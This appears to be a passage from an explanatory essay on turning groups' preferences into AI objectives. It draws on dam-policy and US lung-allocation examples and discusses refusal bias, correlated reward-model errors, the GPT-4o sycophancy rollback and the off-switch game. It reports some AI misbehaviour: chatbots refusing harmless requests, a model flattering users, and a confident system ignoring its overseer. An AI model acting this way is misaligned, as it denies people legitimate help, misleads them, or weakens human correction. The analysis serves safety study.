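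A set of policies that covers everyone's weights can also lack a compromise. Suppose the controller can score 100 for power and 0 for fish, or the reverse, or 45 for both. Whatever the weights, the middle policy totals 45 and one of the extremes totals at least 50, so training on a weighted sum never produces the middle policy. But if a power user gives power a weight of 0.9 and an angler gives it 0.1, each extreme scores 90 for one and 10 for the other. The middle policy scores 45 for both, and they might well settle on it if they saw it.

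Developers can find such policies by training on a combination of the groups' totals. Some researchers use the generalised Gini function, which sorts the totals from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of two thirds and one third, it picks plan L from the four replacement dams. Equal weights make it the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest total makes it the minimum rule.

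The MaxMin-RLHF experiments used the minimum rule. In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no system that gave each stakeholder a separate value model over several objectives and then combined the models fairly.

Training for the worst-off group also concentrates optimisation on whichever reward model gives the lowest score. If that model represents a small group that has supplied few judgements, it is probably the easiest to over-optimise.

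### One group's veto, and the safety of refusing

The minimum rule can also give one dissatisfied group control over everybody else's outcome. Suppose the authority adds a third group, the owners of a few riverside cabins, who dislike every plan. They score the high dam (A) at 12, no dam (B) at 11, the lower dam (C) at 9 and the half-empty reservoir (D) at 10. The minimum rule now picks A instead of C, so the anglers lose 36 points and the cabin owners gain 3. The regret rule still picks C, because the cabin owners score it only 3 points below their favourite.

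A group can also exploit the minimum rule by understating its scores. With the four replacement plans, power users can get L instead of M by subtracting 20 points from all their totals, or K by subtracting 30. Subtracting the same amount from every total doesn't change regret, which depends only on differences, but a group can still influence regret by exaggerating those differences. An authority can question a group that scores everything suspiciously low. A program that infers scores from people's choices needs its own safeguard, such as using the same zero point and maximum spread for every group.

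A chatbot can avoid very low scores by refusing to answer. Suppose people ask it for jokes about two political parties. Each party's supporters give a joke about the other side 90 points, a joke about their own side 30, and a refusal 40. If the chatbot applies the minimum rule to each request separately, it refuses both, because the lowest score is 40 for a refusal and 30 for a joke. The Nash product also leads to two refusals if refusal is the fallback, because each joke leaves one side worse off than a refusal would. Under the regret rule, the chatbot tells both jokes, because the side being mocked scores a joke only 10 points below a refusal, while the other side scores a refusal 50 points below the joke.

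If developers apply the minimum rule to the policy as a whole, a chatbot that tells both jokes does better, because it gives each group an average of 60 instead of 40. Each group puts up with something it dislikes in return for something it likes, as in plan H. These trades need limits, because a group shouldn't have to accept serious harm on one request in return for amusement on another. But a system can end up bland because developers applied the rule to each request separately, even when the groups would happily accept something livelier.

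People who lose nothing from a refusal also tend to rate it too highly. A judge comparing answers to somebody else's medical question may find a refusal inoffensive, while the person who asked still doesn't know whether to see a doctor. Developers should therefore ask people who needed an answer how much a refusal harmed them.

### When every group's model is wrong in the same way

It is reasonable to treat an option as safe because it scores well in every group's model, provided the models have different errors. Both river groups originally gave plan C a fish score of 60. If that score came from one hydrologist who was too optimistic about the ladder, the groups' agreement on C adds no evidence that it will work.

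The effect is easy to calculate. If each of $n$ models has errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If ten models each have a typical error of 5 points, the typical error of their average is 1.6 points when the errors are independent but 4.5 when their correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring it below about 4.5. Reward models for different groups may well have correlated errors, because developers often build them from the same pre-trained language model. A search for policies that satisfy every group will then tend to find policies that score well because of a shared mistake.

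The British Columbia committees had a better way to handle possible shared errors. On the Bridge River, specialists disagreed about whether fish would do better with high flows or low ones. The committee recommended testing three flows for four years each and counting the fish, rather than trying to settle the question by agreement. It could have reached full consensus on either theory without learning how the fish would respond. Mattison and colleagues report that early results showed more young salmon and trout in total, mostly because water had returned to a dry stretch below the dam. Further downstream, the total hardly changed and young chinook salmon became less common.

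### People who don't like any of the options

Robertson and Salehi (2020) object in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that ranking a fixed set of options gives people too little say. Their example is San Francisco, where families could rank any of 72 public elementary schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as possible. The system began in 2011, and by 2018 the school board had voted to replace it. Families found it hard to use, and schools remained segregated.

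Families without a car or a convenient bus route couldn't realistically choose a distant school, even though ranking looked equally open to everyone. Some African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they couldn't express by ranking the existing schools. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

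Robertson and Salehi think preferences can still help where people have roughly equal power and resources. They suggest letting families weight factors such as distance and language programmes, which is close to building a value model, and comment on the rules that decide who gets priority. They also want public discussion informed by simulations. In 2014, San Francisco officials rejected a proposed change in priorities after simulations showed it would make access less equal.

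Decision analysts can fairly reply that their method already lets people propose new options, as the British Columbia committees did, but somebody still decides what those options may include. The province's committees could change how a dam released water but couldn't address the land it had flooded or the fisheries it had destroyed. The Bridge River plan was held up for eight years until the St'át'imc Nation reached a separate settlement on those matters in 2011.

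An AI system that searches an open set of policies has no menu of this kind, but its range of actions limits people's choices in much the same way. A program that can only assign pupils to schools cannot build a better school nearby, whatever weights families give it. People therefore need a way to tell someone with the authority to change the problem that the system is solving the wrong one.

Developers can also search for widely acceptable options when setting an AI system's objective, but the method needs some changes. Automated search can find trades like plan H much faster than a committee can, but people must forecast what those trades would do and suggest options the search can't find. Developers should also publish the selection rule and the fallback before they know which policy will win. Otherwise, they can pick whichever rule favours the policy they already prefer.

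## When elicited weights become a standing rule

The United States uses a value model to allocate every donated lung. Since 9 March 2023, a computer has scored each suitable patient out of 100, and the highest scorer gets the first offer. Unlike a river authority's value model, which is used once, this one is a standing rule, meaning it applies automatically to each new case. It is probably the closest public precedent for an AI system with a fixed objective. Within three months, it had harmed a group that its designers expected it to help.

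### Eight minutes of answers

The score belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the American rules for sharing donated organs. Its lung committee started from the 2020 exercise in which 196 people compared criteria using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Alcorn reports that people who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of participants and patients 31%. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise wasn't a public opinion survey.

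The groups' jobs may partly explain their disagreements. Only hospital staff put medical urgency first. Staff at organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, gave top priority to patients who had once donated an organ, while every other group ranked prior donation last or second to last. The general public gave survival after a transplant nearly twice the weight of survival on the waiting list, the reverse of the rules then in force.

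In October 2020, staff showed the committee the trade-offs implied by the answers, in units such as days and miles. Under the old rules, having one day less to live without a transplant counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. Under the public's weights it counted as much as 27 miles, and under the committee's 47. According to the meeting summary (OPTN, 2020), one member found these rates unsettling and would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. Staff had considered asking about detailed scenarios, but thought AHP worked better with patients. Staff also told members that the results weren't binding.

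*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the committee turned these answers into a score. The committee simulated four sets of weights and then six more, and researchers at MIT calculated how much of one goal it would have to give up for each gain on another.

| Attribute | Public exercise, groups counted equally | Adopted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 18% | 25% |
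| Survival after a transplant | 19% | 25% |
| Age under 18 | 22% | 20% |
| Biology that makes donors hard to find | 18% | 15% |
| Past donation of an organ | 11% | 5% |
| Efficient placement, mainly shorter journeys | 10% | 10% |

The committee halved the weight for past donors because very few of them ever need a lung, and any points for them had to be taken from other factors. It settled on 20% for children after simulations in which higher weights hardly raised their transplant rate. It replaced survival one year after a transplant with survival over five years because people had complained that one year was too short.

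The weight on efficiency stayed at 10%. With that weight, the simulation predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list instead of 435, and a median distance of 353 nautical miles between donor and recipient instead of 195. Raising the weight to 20% would have cut the median distance to 236 nautical miles but added 20 deaths.

Judging weights by their consequences is sensible, especially when the original answers took only eight minutes. But the weights then depend on the simulation, so errors in its forecasts can distort the score.

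### Five points that were worth half a point

Patients with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs are compatible with everyone. The old rules generally offered lungs first to patients with the donor's own blood type. The new score dropped that preference and instead gave extra points to patients whose blood type rules out many donors. If a patient's blood type rules out a share $p$ of donors, the points were

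$$5\times\frac{100^{\,p}-1}{99}.$$

Type O rules out half of all donors, the most of any blood type, and for $p=0.5$ the formula gives only about 0.45 of the 5 possible points. A patient would have to be incompatible with every donor to get all 5. The committee had used the same steep curve for height and for antibodies, and antibodies can rule out almost every donor.

The published weight of 5% was therefore about 11 times the actual effect of blood type. If the 25 points for survival after a transplant are spread evenly over five years, being type O counted the same as 33 extra days of expected survival.

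Committee members had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because of simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data. The simulations predicted a higher transplant rate for type O patients under all the options, so extra points might have been unfair to everyone else.

In the first three months, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type rose. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants fell from 46% to 35%. Their share of type O lungs fell from 86% to 68%.

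Registry staff investigated and found that their simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the predicted gain came from transplants that could never have happened. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a notice from HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the network, dates the discovery to July 2023 and states that the live system had screened blood types correctly.

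The committee's leaders then reviewed 11 new scales, using a corrected simulation and a re-ranking of real lists from that spring. They kept the weight at 5 and stretched the scale, so that the points became

$$5\times\frac{25^{\,p/0.5002}-1}{24}.$$

Type O patients now get the full 5 points, type B about 2.2, type A about 0.3 and type AB none. On the same assumption as before, being type O is now worth a year of expected survival instead of 33 days, although the table of weights has not changed. Raising the weight instead would have worked badly, because even a 20% weight on the old scale would have given type O patients only 1.8 points.

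The new scale may still use the wrong attribute. It is based on the share of donors that a blood type rules out, which measures supply but not competition, and type O patients compete with everyone else for type O lungs. The committee considered scales based on the number of patients per compatible donor, but none reached its final six. As a result, a patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors still gets about 0.45 points, while a type O patient gets 5 for the same share. The formula doesn't measure the extra competition that could justify this difference.

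The public had two weeks to comment instead of the usual 45 days or more. OPTN's board approved the change on 22 September 2023, and it took effect on 27 September, 202 days after the score came into use.

### What the change did

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared adult patients in the six and a half months on either side of the change, adjusting for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%, from 40% to 52% of the pre-change rate for type A patients.

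They also estimated what would have happened if the new scale had applied from the start, by applying the later transplant rates to the earlier patients and scaling those rates to keep the total number of transplants the same. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants (plausible range 35 to 81), type A patients about 49 fewer, and type B patients about 10 fewer.

Total deaths on the waiting list would have been the same, at about 105, but with 4.6 fewer among type O patients and 4.8 more among types A and B. Lyden and colleagues call this estimate exploratory because it assumes that changes in donor supply didn't cause the difference.

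The correction therefore shifted lungs and deaths between groups. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would have had no reason to make it. It was an improvement if a patient's chances shouldn't depend on blood type, and avoiding that dependence was one of the policy's goals from the beginning.

The change also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients. Before the change, a patient 175 centimetres tall had a transplant rate 65% higher than one 160 centimetres tall. Afterwards the rate was 42% higher, although the points for height hadn't changed. Lyden and colleagues warn that changing one attribute in a combined score alters the influence of all the others, sometimes in unexpected directions.

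The score as a whole seems to have worked well. OPTN (2024) reported that in the first year the transplant rate rose by 16%, and the rate at which people died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%. Survival six months after a transplant was unchanged, according to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. By October 2025, OPTN (2025) had found significantly lower death rates for people with blood types O and B. Transplant rates had risen for every blood type, though least for type O. These are comparisons between time periods, so changes in donor supply or medical practice may explain part of the improvement.

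The faulty simulation predicted a median distance of 353 miles, close to the early figure of 359. But it predicted that the overall transplant rate would fall by about 10%, and the rate rose. Its accuracy on distance would have been a poor reason to trust its predictions about blood type.

People still disagree about the weights. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports longer journeys and more organs going to someone other than the next patient on the list. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to moving points from blood type and short stature to travel efficiency. It cited modelling that suggested more patients would die waiting, particularly those hardest to match.

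### Wrong forecasts and wrong values

The committee wanted fair access for type O patients both before and after the change, but it had wrongly forecast how many points that would take. Three months of data were enough to reveal the error because the registry had published a prediction for each blood type.

Counting transplants can't reveal an error about values in the same way. If the committee was wrong to halve the weight for past donors, every count could match its forecast and the score would still treat those patients worse than it should. People usually discover such errors when someone objects, as happened with the one-year measure of survival. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that an organ score's accuracy in predicting some outcome doesn't justify using the score to decide who gets an organ.

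The correction was fairly quick because the committee had planned to count transplants by blood type and the fix was to change three numbers in a public table. Five-year survival, which accounts for a quarter of the score, will be much harder to check because five full years of results for the first patients won't be available until March 2028.

People can override the score in individual cases. A hospital can decline an offer, and doctors can ask a review board to give a patient more points. By mid-August 2023, 16 patients had received extra points because their biology made donors hard to find.

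Outsiders had less chance of catching the mistake beforehand. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, point out that the public version of the registry's older simulator dates from 2015 and is a black box. Their replacement has separate parts that researchers can inspect and change.

### Changing a text and changing a system

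When OPTN changed its table, every later offer followed the new points. An AI developer who edits a written specification still has to retrain the system and test whether its behaviour has changed as intended. A reward model has no table or text to edit, so developers have to collect new comparisons and retrain it. Any side effects will be harder to trace than the effect on short patients.

A specification and a reward can also conflict. By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against flattering users. On 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

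*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model anyway.

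Three days is much faster than 202, but OpenAI had an earlier version to go back to and the fault was obvious to users. A fault present in every earlier version would have required new training. If the fault had been less obvious, such as worse advice for one group of people, users might not have complained, and nobody had published a forecast that would have exposed the difference.

### Public input to AI specifications

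OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024 and has since issued dated revisions with a record of changes. A December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible answers to contentious requests and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with those a model produced by following the Model Spec, and found broad agreement.

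OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. For example, it kept restricting political content tailored to particular groups, although many participants would have allowed more of it.

In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, which revealed two groups with different opinions. To choose statements, the researchers multiplied the groups' levels of agreement, much as the Nash product multiplies gains, so a statement that only one group liked was unlikely to be chosen.

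About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own at the time. The public version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The researchers trained one small model on each version, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in a standard test and was about as good at language and mathematics. The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights.

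In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which replaced the earlier list of principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why. Its staff wrote the document, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic expects to revise the constitution, just as OpenAI expects to revise its Model Spec.

Each company decides for itself what its document contains. The lung committee also departed from the public's answers, but federal rules required it to publish a specific proposal, invite comments and win a separate board's approval. Those rules also require periodic review. People who took part in the AI exercises had no comparable way to challenge the result.

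### A system that doubts its objective

The lung score kept giving type O patients 0.455 points until people changed the number. Some researchers want AI systems to treat their objective as evidence of what people want, which could be incomplete or wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that designers choose a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the set of weights they wrote down, $w$ the set they really want and $\tilde M$ the situations they considered, the system calculates

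$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\,P(w).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that designers who want $w$ would have written $\tilde w$ for those situations. The second is how plausible $w$ was to begin with.

The river authority left out water temperature because the water stayed cool under all four plans. It would have written the same reward however much or little it cared about temperature. A gate controller using this method would therefore treat the importance of temperature as unknown, and if it also planned cautiously, it would avoid warming the river. The researchers tested the idea in a simple simulated landscape, using a reward whose designer hadn't thought about lava. A system that optimized the literal reward crossed the lava, while one that used their method went around it.

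The method can protect the salmon eggs only if the controller can detect temperature. Caution about everything unfamiliar could also be dangerous, because the controller would need to open the gates in a record flood, which is also unfamiliar.

Assistance games extend the idea to a system that can learn from people while it acts. The system and a person both do well when the person's preferences are met, but only the person knows what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asks when such a system would let the person stop it. Suppose an action has an unknown value $U$ to the person, and stopping is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly,

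$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(E[U],\,0),$$

so letting the person decide is at least as good as acting alone or stopping.

Suppose the controller thinks a new schedule has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points and a 30% chance of costing 15. Using it without asking is worth 2.5 points on average, and asking a perfect reviewer is worth 7. Even if the reviewer is wrong one time in five, asking is worth 4.7.

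The main objection is that this willingness to defer depends on uncertainty, which shrinks as the system learns. If the controller becomes 99% sure that the schedule is good, it gains by asking only if the reviewer is wrong less than about 1.5% of the time. This does little harm if its confidence is justified. But the controller might be 99% sure because its model of people's preferences leaves out something they care about, and then it would ignore the reviewer who could have pointed out the omission. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples of this failure.

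Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind assistance games, replies in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the system should never rule out any preferences that people might have. Someone reaching for the off switch would then always count as evidence that the system had misunderstood. This works against complete certainty, but the controller in the example already allows a 1% chance that it is wrong, which is too little doubt to make it defer to people. Nobody knows how to write down a starting set that includes every human preference, either.

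A safer approach is to require a system to accept correction whatever it believes about the action being corrected. Anthropic takes this approach in its 2026 constitution by asking Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training could have given it bad values without anyone noticing. Claude may object openly but shouldn't resist through deception or sabotage. Whether Claude behaves this way still depends on training, so developers have to test it.

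A shared system also needs a rule about whose correction it accepts. Electricity users might approve a gate schedule that anglers would stop. Making the system uncertain about its objective, or obedient, doesn't settle which group should prevail. In lung allocation, a board with published procedures settles such conflicts.

### Who can stop a bad rule

| | Lung score | Chatbot trained on a fixed objective |
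|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the start | Published for each blood type | Test results, seldom a forecast of which groups will gain or lose |
| First sign of a mistake | Transplant counts after three months | Complaints, or tests of behaviour that someone thought to check |
| Time to revise | 202 days from the start | Days if an earlier version is good enough, longer if the system needs new training |
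| Who approves a revision | OPTN's board, after public comment | The company |
| Who can reject a single result | The hospital or patient | The user, but usually not other people whom the answer affects |

About 1,700 adults received lungs before the scale changed, while a popular chatbot gives that many answers within seconds. Speed matters less if each mistake is small and easy to undo. The larger difference is that an AI system may influence the ratings and opinions people use to judge it, whereas the lung score could not affect the counts that exposed its fault.

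AI developers can adapt the lung committee's way of revising a rule. Before releasing a system, they should publish how they expect it to affect different groups, and afterwards let someone outside the company check those forecasts and demand a revision. They also need to test the retrained system, since correcting the specification may not correct the system's behaviour. Monitoring reports come too late to prevent irreversible harm, so limits against it have to be in place before the system acts.
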